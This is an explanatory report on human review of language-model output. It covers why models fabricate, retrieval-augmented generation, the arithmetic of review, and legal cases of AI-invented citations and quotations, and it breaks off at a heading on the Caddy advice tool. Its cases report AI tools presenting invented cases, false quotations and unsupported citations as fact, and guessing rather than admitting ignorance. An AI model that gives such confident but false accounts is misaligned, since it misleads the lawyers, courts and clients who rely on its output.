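# Human review of language-model output: retrieval, drafting and summarisation compared with autonomous answers

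## How retrieval, drafting and summarisation put a person between the model and the reader

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It can answer questions, draft letters and condense long documents, but its prose is just as fluent when the content is wrong. Many organisations therefore do not let a model answer the public directly or make decisions. They use it to find documents for an employee, draft a reply for the employee to send, or summarise a long record for an official to read before making a decision.

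Such a deployment is human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person must see the model's output, and can change or reject it, before it takes effect. An autonomous answer reaches the person affected without anyone checking it first. The operator is the employee or volunteer, such as a call-centre agent, who uses the output to serve someone else. The reviewer is the person who checks the output, often the operator but sometimes a supervisor. An operator who reviews the output may have a caller waiting.

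### Why language models fabricate

Fabricated output, which researchers usually call hallucination, is a statement, quotation or source that the model presents as fact but that its sources or the world do not support. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. All three gave a wrong answer rather than "I don't know": ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

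Kalai and colleagues' explanation starts with pretraining, when developers fit the model to an enormous body of text. The model learns spelling and grammar from patterns that recur throughout that text, but a private person's birthday follows no pattern. If the text rarely or never gives it, a model fitted to thousands of other sentences about birthdays will still fill in a date. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing the task of writing a valid statement with that of judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at judging, and greater skill doesn't help it judge a fact that has no pattern. In a simplified setting, the rate of false statements is also at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model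 should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the text mentions them constantly. The result holds even if the training text contains no falsehoods.

Later training removes many of these errors, but the usual way of scoring models undermines this by rewarding guesses. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

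*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) sets out a proof that fabrication is inevitable. For any computable model, the proof constructs a set of correct answers that disagrees with the model on at least one question. This shows that every model makes some errors, but not how many of them occur on the questions a housing office or a hospital receives.

Error rates have dropped a good deal. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of a factual-recall test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. It answered 79 percent of all the questions correctly, got about 12 percent wrong, and declined or partly answered the remaining 9 percent or so. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best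 models scored barely above zero, even though the questions were easier. The remaining errors are mostly in what the model has to recall or work out. *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models in small simulated worlds where the truth is known exactly, found that the strongest models were close to perfect on information directly in front of them but still unreliable from memory, which is why giving the model the right document is appealing.

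### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Retrieval means finding passages relevant to a question in a fixed set of documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), named after the paper *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), the model then writes its answer from those passages. Software first splits the documents into blocks of text. When a question arrives, a search component selects the few blocks that look most relevant and puts them in the prompt with the question. The model usually adds links from statements in its answer to the passages they are based on.

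*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) puts the process in one line:

P(answer | question) = P(passages | question) × P(answer | question, passages)

The search component supplies the first factor and the model supplies the second, and either can go wrong. Search may return outdated passages. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems, notes that search may also return passages that are on the right subject but do not contain the answer, or that conflict with one another.

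A model can fail even when good evidence is available. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on facts that had changed after their training ended. On 8 August 2026 they asked a model with web search whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them, and confirmed the claim with a citation to PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Search still raised accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. But answers written from the short extracts on the results page were out of date 6.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent when the model cited a page it had opened. Putting the evidence in the prompt helped most. One model endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes when it had to find the page itself, and none when the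 same page was already in its prompt.

That last result favours systems that work from a fixed, curated set of documents. But when an answer mixes sentences taken from the source with sentences that have no basis in it, the two still look the same to the reader.

### Three kinds of error and what gives them away

An outright fabrication, such as a court judgment that never existed, is in one respect the easiest error to catch, because a reviewer who looks for the judgment will not find it.

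Misrepresentation of a real source is harder to detect, because the source exists. In Cossio's example, an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary states that the regulator rejected it. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on the open web. They put 11,200 real questions to ten models with search and compared 761,495 citations with the cited pages. The sentence distorted the page it cited in 30.6 percent of cases, ranging from 12.3 to 44.9 percent across models. Another model graded the citations, though its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample. In most of the failures, the page did not support the claim at all. Users rarely open the link and read the page, but anyone who did would have had a good chance of noticing the problem.

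A statement can also be true even though it is not in the source. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds a manuscript date that the reference text does not give. The date may well be right. A reviewer who deletes everything that is not in the source will remove some correct statements as well as invented ones.

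An omission is relevant information that is in the source but missing from the output. Cossio groups omitted details with misrepresentation, which makes sense for classifying model behaviour. But a reviewer will find an omission harder to notice than a false sentence, because there is no false statement to doubt and every link still works.

### The three patterns, step by step

In the retrieval pattern, the operator types a question, such as which households qualify for a grant. The system returns passages from the organisation's guidance, or a short answer with links to them. The operator sees the answer and the passages side by side, opens a link if in doubt, and then tells the client what the guidance says. Checking a statement can take seconds, provided the link leads to the exact paragraph rather than to a ninety-page manual. If the system shows only passages, there is no generated text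 to contain errors, but the search can still miss the relevant paragraph, leaving the operator with no link to it.

In drafting, the model takes an incoming message, sometimes with the sender's file or earlier correspondence, and writes a reply for a human operator to edit, send or discard. The operator sees a finished letter in a confident tone. Some systems attach sources; without them, the operator has to check the draft against what they already know or look things up. An experienced operator may spot a wrong deadline at a glance, but a new one, who probably finds the draft most useful, may not. Once sent, the reply is the organisation's own statement to the recipient.

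A summary condenses a long record, such as a medical history or an interview transcript, into a page or two. The official reads the summary and either bases a decision on it or files it, and later readers may then rely on it too. The record is the best thing to check the summary against and is normally available, but reading it in full is the work the summary was supposed to save. Links can make it faster to check what the summary contains, but only someone who reads the original or already knows it will notice an omission. An extractive summary selects sentences from the record, while an abstractive one paraphrases them, and Alansari and Luqman note that paraphrase is more likely to introduce false information. Extractive summaries can still omit information.

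With an autonomous answer, a member of the public types the question and reads the reply. The system may be identical to one used for retrieval, including the links it provides. Any checking is left to this reader, whom a mistake would hurt. They often have no training, no access to the file and no colleague to ask, and may act on the reply immediately.

Putting a person in the workflow does not guarantee that they check the output. *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation*, an Aalto University course on building such systems, distinguishes review from approval: "review checks quality, while approval preserves authority". An official who skims a summary and signs the decision has preserved authority but may have checked nothing. The course also warns that judging the work of other people or machines is tiring, and that tired people judge badly.

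Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. They were specialists with the evidence in front of them, so neither expertise nor access to the source fully protects against the bias. The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in its rules on human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research as mixed, since people have caught automated systems' errors in some settings but the bias has hindered them in others. It also notes the irony that developers often build these systems to outperform human experts and then appoint the same experts to supervise them.

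### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a model produces N outputs, of which a share p contain an error. The detection rate d is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. The reviewer also introduces errors into a share e of the correct outputs.

Of the Np faulty outputs, Np(1 − d) get past the reviewer. Of the N(1 − p) correct ones, the reviewer spoils N(1 − p)e. Uncaught errors, meaning those still present after review, therefore number

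N[p(1 − d) + (1 − p)e].

Without review there would be Np errors. Review helps only if pd > (1 − p)e, or equivalently, p > e/(d + e).

A hypothetical service sends 10,000 replies. The model gets 4 percent wrong, and reviewers correct 70 percent of the faulty replies but introduce errors into 0.5 percent of the good ones. Reviewers leave 120 errors and add 48, for a total of 168, compared with 400 without review. The table keeps the reviewers the same and varies the model.

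| Error rate of the model | Errors with no review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | 168 |
| 1% | 100 | about 80 |
| 0.5% | 50 | about 65 |

A model with a 1 percent error rate and no reviewers leaves fewer errors than a 4 percent model with diligent reviewers (100 against 168). Below an error rate of about 0.7 percent, these reviewers add more errors than they remove. The lower rows of the table probably overestimate how well review works, because they assume that reviewers stay just as alert when errors become rare.

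*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) derives the same identity for an automated checker that compares chemical claims with databases. It splits d into catching an error and repairing it. The checker repaired 80 to 97 percent of the cases it flagged, but the share of errors it caught ranged from 19 to 94 percent depending on the type of claim. For molecular formulas, the predicted final error rate was 4.5 percent and the observed rate was 4 percent. With a database to supply the right value, the final error rate depended almost entirely on how many errors the checker caught. People may be weak at repair as well as detection. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos objected to 44 percent of the planted errors but seldom changed their own ratings as a result.

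The spoiling rate e splits the same way, into raising a false alarm and acting on it. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model reviewed its own answers and rejected 18 of the correct ones, or 35 percent. The revision step left 15 of these unchanged and made the other three wrong. If it had acted on every rejection, accuracy would have been lower than with no review. The experiment had no human reviewers, so its rates are a poor guide to those in an office, but a person who raises many false alarms is likewise harmless only as long as nobody acts on them.

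Review also takes time. At three minutes each, checking the hypothetical 10,000 replies takes 500 hours. With the 4 percent model, this removes a net 232 errors, or a little over two hours per error. With the 1 percent model, it removes about 20, or about 25 hours per error.

Whether it is worth spending two hours or twenty-four depends on how much damage an error does. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a simple model of that choice. If it takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there, ten minutes to fix it, and 600 minutes to deal with one that escapes, checking saves time only while the error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent. The model also assumes that reviewers choose their detection rate by deciding how long to look. A reviewer who knows the true error rate looks for less time as the language model improves, so about 0.85 percent of all outputs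 still go out with an error, whether the language model started at 10 percent or at 2. A better language model therefore shortens review but doesn't reduce the share of outputs that go out with errors until its own error rate falls below that threshold.

The danger is a reviewer who thinks the model is more accurate than it is. With these figures, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate tenfold appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses over 33 once the time lost to missed errors is counted, provided the true rate is high enough that this reviewer still does some checking. Lijo tested the idea on AI reviewers checking briefs that each contained nine financial figures. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their real error rate, the reviewers checked seven fewer figures per brief and passed a wrong one in 22.5 percent of briefs, up from none. Human reviewers with real stakes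 may behave differently.

Counting errors also treats a misspelt name and a wrong drug dose as equal. Suppose 40 of the 400 errors in the hypothetical service are serious. Reviewers who correct 272 of the 360 minor errors but only 8 of the 40 serious ones still have a detection rate of 70 percent. This pattern is plausible when the minor errors are visible on the page and the serious ones are omissions.

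An organisation that cannot check every output may use sampling review, in which someone checks only a share of them, usually after they have been used. This does little for the people who received the faulty ones, but it can provide an estimate of p, which the other calculations need. Good estimates take a lot of checking. In Lijo's example, a reviewer would need to see 352 drafts in a row without an error to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 percent.

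### What to ask of a deployment

The formula is only as accurate as the numbers put into it, and calling a system "human-in-the-loop" does not provide any of them. Five questions can help estimate those numbers.

- Who looks? A reviewer's knowledge sets a limit on what they can catch in a draft without sources, and a junior employee may lack the standing to reject one.
- What do they look at? It may be a single sentence with a link, a finished letter, or one page in place of two hundred.
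- How much time do they have? *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists too little time among the things that stop people noticing a fault, along with poor interfaces, lapses of attention and lack of training.
- Against which source can they check, and do they open it? The original record, a linked passage and the reviewer's own memory are very different standards.
- What did anyone measure? Minutes saved and staff satisfaction reveal nothing about d or e. To estimate those, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains, someone has to settle the right answer for a set of examples independently of the reviewer. If all that exists is one fallible judgment per output, the true error rate generally cannot be recovered from it. Harm to the people served needs a further measurement, of what happened to them after the output took effect.

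## Legal research: invented citations and the lawyers who should have checked them

In 2023 two New York lawyers suing the airline Avianca for an injured client used ChatGPT to find supporting cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, records what followed in *Mata v. Avianca*. The lawyers' brief relied on at least six decisions that did not exist, with quotations and citations to further decisions. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the two lawyers, they stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm, and made them write to every judge named on an invented opinion. In a later ruling on similar misconduct, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) notes that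 the brief had put a real appeals judge, Patrick Higginbotham, on the panel that supposedly decided *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

Castel attached a copy of the invented *Varghese* opinion to the ruling as an example, marked with a warning not to cite it. According to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, both imported the opinion's full text along with the ruling and added links from it to other fake cases. They removed the text within a few days. Until then, lawyers using these databases to check whether the case was real could have found it there.

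A lawyer who drafts with a chatbot both operates it and reviews its output. The conditions for review are unusually good because the lawyer has professional training and a duty to check, and each citation gives the volume and page where the source should be. Looking up *Varghese* before filing would have shown that the case was invented.

### What the database of court decisions counts

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on the problem. It listed 116 cases that May, according to Willison's blog entry *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), and 712 by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The October 2026 figure below comes from Vaquill, which sells legal data, and the November figure comes from Robert's *Meet the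 researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

| Date | Decisions listed |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Some of the early growth must reflect Charlotin catching up on older decisions, but courts were also dealing with more of these filings. Vaquill downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted the American entries involving a lawyer: 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

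Of the 1,492 American entries in that download, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Someone without a lawyer who asks a chatbot for cases and files what it writes is using an autonomous answer, and the first qualified person to look at it is the opposing lawyer or the judge. So in about 60 percent of the American entries, nobody qualified reviewed the output before filing. In about 40 percent, review by a lawyer failed or never took place.

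The quarterly count may be falling. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. The latest figures will probably rise, because Charlotin finds some decisions late. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, and at most 117 of those can date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were from earlier periods. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and does not think the number of cases is large, all things considered.

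Some evidence suggests that newer models do not always invent fewer cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 resulting citations. GPT-3.5 models got around 25 percent wrong, meaning that the case did not exist or the name did not match the reference. The best release of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, got 1.23 percent wrong, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.57 percent wrong. All eight models predate the fall in court cases during 2026, so Charlotin may still be right about the cause. The newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which gave a reviewer more to check.

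The database cannot provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many of those contained errors that no one noticed. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on fabricated material, plus a few in which the use of AI was unconfirmed. As the UNC Law Library observes, the only visible cases are those in which someone was caught and the court wrote about it. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction.

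### What retrieval changes

A chatbot working from memory may invent a plausible name and number for an obscure court decision, just as it may invent a birthday. A legal research tool that retrieves from a collection of real decisions is much more likely to name cases that exist. Some vendors went further in their marketing, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested such promises in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), which appeared in a journal in 2025. They registered their method in advance and put 202 legal questions to the 2024 versions of three commercial products: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Some were general research questions, and others concerned particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, asked for simple facts, or rested on a false premise. An answer counted as a hallucination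 if it stated something false or cited a source that did not support it. Hallucination rates for the three products ranged from 17 percent for Lexis+ AI to 33 percent for Westlaw's tool, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4 without retrieval.

Those rates were measured before any lawyer checked the answers. The researchers also designed some of the questions to trip the tools up, so a lawyer with routine queries might have seen fewer errors. The definition is much broader than the one Liu and colleagues used for ChatGPT, which excluded real cases cited for the wrong point. The two sets of percentages therefore cannot show whether legal tools improved between 2024 and 2025.

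More recent tests involve harder tasks. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), an article from the non-profit Free Law Project, describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which models wrote whole briefs and could search real case law. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client had no need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. The cases they cited existed, so a reviewer who looked up every citation would still miss most of these errors.

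Tools sold to lawyers also appear in the court decisions. Most entries in the database do not identify the software, but Vaquill found 117 American entries involving lawyers that did. About half named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a legal product such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis. These numbers cannot show which tool is safer, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with each one.

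A lawyer also has to know whether the tool is retrieving anything. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* recounts how outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm put nonexistent authorities into eight court filings. The lawyer who used the AI platform wrongly believed that it was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked its own citations. The mistake was reasonable, since the software's citations look the same either way, but it meant the lawyer saw no reason to check them.

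### Why a real case is harder to check than an invented one

An American case citation gives a volume, a series of law reports and a page, often followed by the exact page that supports the point. Looking up the first page takes a moment, needs no legal judgment, and shows whether the case exists and has the right name. The reviewer can then run the case through a citator, a service that shows whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision. A case can pass both checks and still not support the point it is cited for. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that even a quick skim may reassure the reviewer, since the case does concern a related area of law. The error appears only when someone reads the relevant part of the opinion and compares it with the sentence in the brief.

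LawNext (2026), a legal technology news site, reports that a brief before the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit quoted a case called *Adcock-Ladd* on when a lawsuit counts as frivolous. The case is real, but it doesn't contain the quoted sentence and has nothing to do with frivolous lawsuits. It was a dispute over which city's rates should determine lawyers' fees. A reader who knew the case would have spotted the error immediately, but anyone else would have had to open the case to find it.

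The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, sees the problem moving in this direction. Elrod writes that fabrication now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases. The brief in that appeal contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. One misstatement was that an earlier decision had reversed a penalty against a lawyer, when it had upheld the penalty. Government lawyers have also submitted such briefs. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court found that an assistant US attorney had knowingly submitted a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings.

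Claims about what a court left out are even harder to check. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a set of 3,396 claims for testing whether models can check legal statements, includes claims that a court declined to consider some common defence that never came up. To refute such a claim, a reviewer has to read the whole decision and establish that the defence is absent, much as a reader of a summary has to read the full record to find an omission.

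### How errors got through law firms' own checks

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in the United States, advises OpenAI on the safe deployment of AI. The firm made AI training compulsory and had a rule to verify everything the tools produced. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings, containing inaccuracies that the people preparing it had missed. According to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*, the firm later admitted that its standard review before filing had also failed to detect them.

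The opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, caught the errors and told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist (Legal Cheek, 2026). According to Above the Law (2026), a legal news site, the Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich learned of the errors on a Thursday, a week after the filing, and wrote to the judge that Saturday to apologise. A list of the errors ran to three pages. Sullivan & Cromwell then rechecked all its other filings in the case and found no more errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*.

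The nonexistent case matters most here because anyone who looked it up would have found the error. If it passed two stages of review at a firm with these resources, probably nobody looked it up at either stage, whatever the policy required. A finished motion looks the same whether or not someone has opened the cases, so the second reviewer may well have assumed that the first had checked them. The motion was also an emergency, so haste may have contributed.

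Something similar happened in Delaware a few months earlier. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* by a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to check AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had completed AI ethics training. The lawyer used an AI search tool to draft and condense arguments, gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without rechecking the citations. The other side told the court that the brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions.

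A corrected version arrived the next day. The quotation marks were gone, but the false descriptions of what the cases decided remained, so the opponents had to write to the court again. In the previous section's terms, the opponents had detected the error but the lawyer had failed to repair it. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally. It did not penalise the firm, because the firm had safeguards, and it saw no point in ordering more training because the lawyer already led the firm's training.

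The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) involves a retrieval tool from a major legal publisher. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug charges and was appealing against a longer sentence for playing a leading role. The court appointed him a lawyer with 40 years' experience and no disciplinary record. One of the lawyer's staff uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, the AI system that comes with Westlaw, and had it write the first draft of a brief. The lawyer then spent six hours adding to the draft in the same file, and did much the same for a second brief.

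All the authorities at issue were real, but three quotations attributed to them were not. The briefs also said that the Sixth Circuit had reversed a longer sentence of this kind in an earlier case, *Washington*, when it had upheld one. They said there was no evidence in another case, *Anthony*, that the defendant had supervised anybody, although that defendant had conceded supervising someone. Both mistakes favoured Farris, and a lawyer has little reason to doubt a case that helps the client.

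The judges began to suspect AI use because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found the false quotations while reading the briefs, and ordered the lawyer to supply copies of every authority cited. He admitted that he had not adequately checked the draft. He said he had spent six hours adding to it, but he could have found the errors only by reading the cases it cited.

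The court refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, sent the matter to disciplinary authorities and removed him from the case. It also locked the briefs, so a new lawyer had to start again and Farris had to wait longer for an answer about his sentence. This is one of the few cases in which the harm to the client is clear from the record. In the Delaware case, the clients won their fee dispute anyway.

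### A randomised trial with law students

Court cases show only the failures of review, so they can't be used to estimate how often it works. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025) reports a randomised trial that partly fills this gap. The researchers registered the trial as *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* and ran it between October and November 2024. Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine, describes the design. 127 law students at Michigan and Minnesota each completed six tasks that practising lawyers had helped to develop, such as writing an email to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a legal complaint. They did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and two with Vincent AI, a legal research tool that uses retrieval. The researchers randomised which tool went with which task.

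Both tools raised the quality of the work. They also raised productivity, a measure combining quality and time, in five of the six tasks, by about 38 to 115 percent with Vincent AI and 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview. Students using o1-preview, a reasoning model, produced deeper legal analysis, but their finished work also contained more fabricated material. Students using Vincent AI handed in roughly as much fabricated material as students working without AI.

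That last comparison is the most useful result in this field for a firm choosing a tool, because it measures uncaught errors. It suggests that retrieval combined with human editing can keep fabrication near the ordinary human level while saving time. The trial does not separate the effect of retrieval from the effect of editing. Vincent AI may have invented little in these tasks, or its links may have made checking easier and the students used them. To tell which, the researchers would have had to count the errors in each tool's output before the students edited it.

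The students were also working on set exercises, with no client or deadline of their own, and knew that someone would mark their work. A lawyer who is late with a filing might check less. But both tools are now two years old, and a current reasoning model with search would combine features that the trial tested separately.

### Automatic citation checkers and what they miss

If lawyers do not open the cases they cite, software might check them instead. The simplest tools look up each citation in a database and report whether it exists. Hicks describes a free tool on CourtListener, Free Law Project's collection of court records, that checks one citation at a time. A version for software developers checks all the citations in a brief against a database of more than 18 million. This kind of check would have caught the invented citations in *Mata*, but it would have passed every authority at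 issue in Farris's briefs.

A failed lookup does not prove that a citation is invented, because some real decisions are available only from commercial publishers and a free tool may not find them. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson add in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that free databases often lack the official page numbers, so a checker cannot always tell whether a quotation is on the cited page. People without lawyers have the same problem, since few can pay for Westlaw.

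Some checkers go further and use a language model to read the case. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI-written text was unlikely. They added 300 model-generated statements about what courts had decided. GPT-5, as an agent that could search legal databases and the web, found 84.4 percent of the errors overall. The table shows GPT-5's results for each type of error and the check a person would need to make. It also includes two types from Hicks that the experiment did not cover.

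| Error | What exposes it | Share found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist, or has another name | A lookup | Nearly all |
| A quotation has a word or two changed | The text of the opinion | 95.2% |
| The case does not support the point | A careful reading of the opinion | 83.2% |
| The page number is wrong | The cited page | 52.8% |
| A later court overturned the decision | A citator | Not tested |
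| The argument harms the client | A lawyer who knows the case | Not tested |

False alarms are the main drawback. GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, was 55.0 percent. This implies that only about 41 percent of its warnings were correct. Real briefs usually contain fewer errors than these excerpts, so an even larger share of warnings would be false. However, the agent also found more than ten mistakes that human authors had made in the original briefs, including a wrong volume number and a misquoted preposition.

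Missing page numbers explain some of the failures in that experiment. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) removed this problem by giving the model the cited page and asking whether it supported the statement in the filing. The test used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from lawyers' briefs. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the fourteen model configurations detected the error between 93 and 100 percent of the time. When Verma changed only the page number, they detected it 37 to 61 percent of the time in the opinions and 52 to 83 percent in the briefs. The models tended to accept a page because it concerned the same subject, and a person skimming the case would make the same mistake.

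Asking the models to verify support on the exact page raised the detection rate by up to 28 percentage points for the opinions and 36 for the briefs, but also produced more false alarms. Some of the apparent misses may be debatable, because a neighbouring page occasionally supports the point, or at least a reasonable lawyer could think so. Three legal analysts who judged a sample agreed with the expected answers 88 percent of the time for opinions and 84 percent for briefs. Models have also improved since Verma ran the test.

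In a hypothetical brief with 40 citations, one is to the wrong page. On Verma's figures for briefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have an 83 percent chance of flagging the wrong citation and would also flag about five correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 would flag only about two correct ones, but would have a 54 percent chance of catching the error. With either model, the lawyer would have a handful of pages to read instead of 40. But treating the unflagged citations as verified would be dangerous, because Claude Opus 4.6 would miss the wrong one nearly half the time.

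A checker that reads only the cited authority also cannot detect a better case the brief should have cited, or an argument dropped between drafts.

### The opposing side and the judge as further reviewers

Most of the errors in this section came to light because someone outside the firm read the document. In litigation, the opposing lawyers receive the whole filing, are trained to understand it, and can open the same published cases. They also have a motive to look for errors, because finding a fabrication damages the other side's credibility and sometimes ends the case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge, having already imposed sanctions that terminated the case, ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Judges, often with help from law clerks, then have to read the cited authorities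 themselves to decide a case.

Few other settings have a comparable check. A patient who receives a drafted message has no opposing doctor with a reason to attack it, and a benefits claimant usually cannot see the guidance an adviser relied on. Errors may be more likely to be found and published in law than elsewhere, so the large number exposed doesn't show that lawyers are unusually careless with AI.

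But these outside readers do not always have the chance to check. The Sullivan & Cromwell motion sought *ex parte* relief, which a judge grants without first hearing the other side. In the *Fletcher* appeal the errors were in a reply brief, normally the last brief filed, and Elrod describes how the court itself checked the cases and then could not find the online summaries that the lawyer blamed. An opponent without a lawyer may have neither the skill nor the database access to check. Opposing lawyers may also be relying on AI, as both sides were in a dispute reported by Amir (2026) in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*.

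Checking citations also takes time, often from people who did not choose to use the model. An opponent may spend hours establishing that one citation does not exist on a page that a lawyer can generate in seconds. Liu and colleagues cite courts that consider opposing counsel, clerks and judges poorly placed to do this checking, and one judge who called it an "enormous waste of judicial resources". Some courts have tried to make the person filing responsible for it. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require anyone filing to verify that their legal authorities exist and that the citations are accurate. The Fifth Circuit had considered requiring lawyers to certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but decided against it because existing rules already made them responsible for accuracy.

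Much legal work never reaches a court. A lawyer's email telling a client that a claim is out of time may rest on a misread case. The client has no reason to look the case up and may give up the claim.

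## Draft answers for call-centre agents and advice workers

Like that lawyer's client, people who phone an advice charity about a debt or a benefit claim have no easy way to check what they hear. Citizens Advice, a network of about 250 independent charities in England and Wales, gives one-to-one advice to more than 2.5 million people a year. No opposing side reviews what its advisers tell callers, so any checking has to happen inside the office.

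Much of that checking falls to supervisors. According to Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, a trainee with a difficult case would message a supervisor, who picked out the legal issues and suggested what to do. As demand grew and experienced supervisors became scarce, clients waited longer. Caddy is meant to shorten that wait while keeping the supervisor involved. The Citizens Advice group for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford built the first version with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government team that makes AI tools for public services. They began introducing it at two centres in Greater Manchester in 2024, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI and Citizens Advice develop AI assistant*.

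### How a question passes through Caddy

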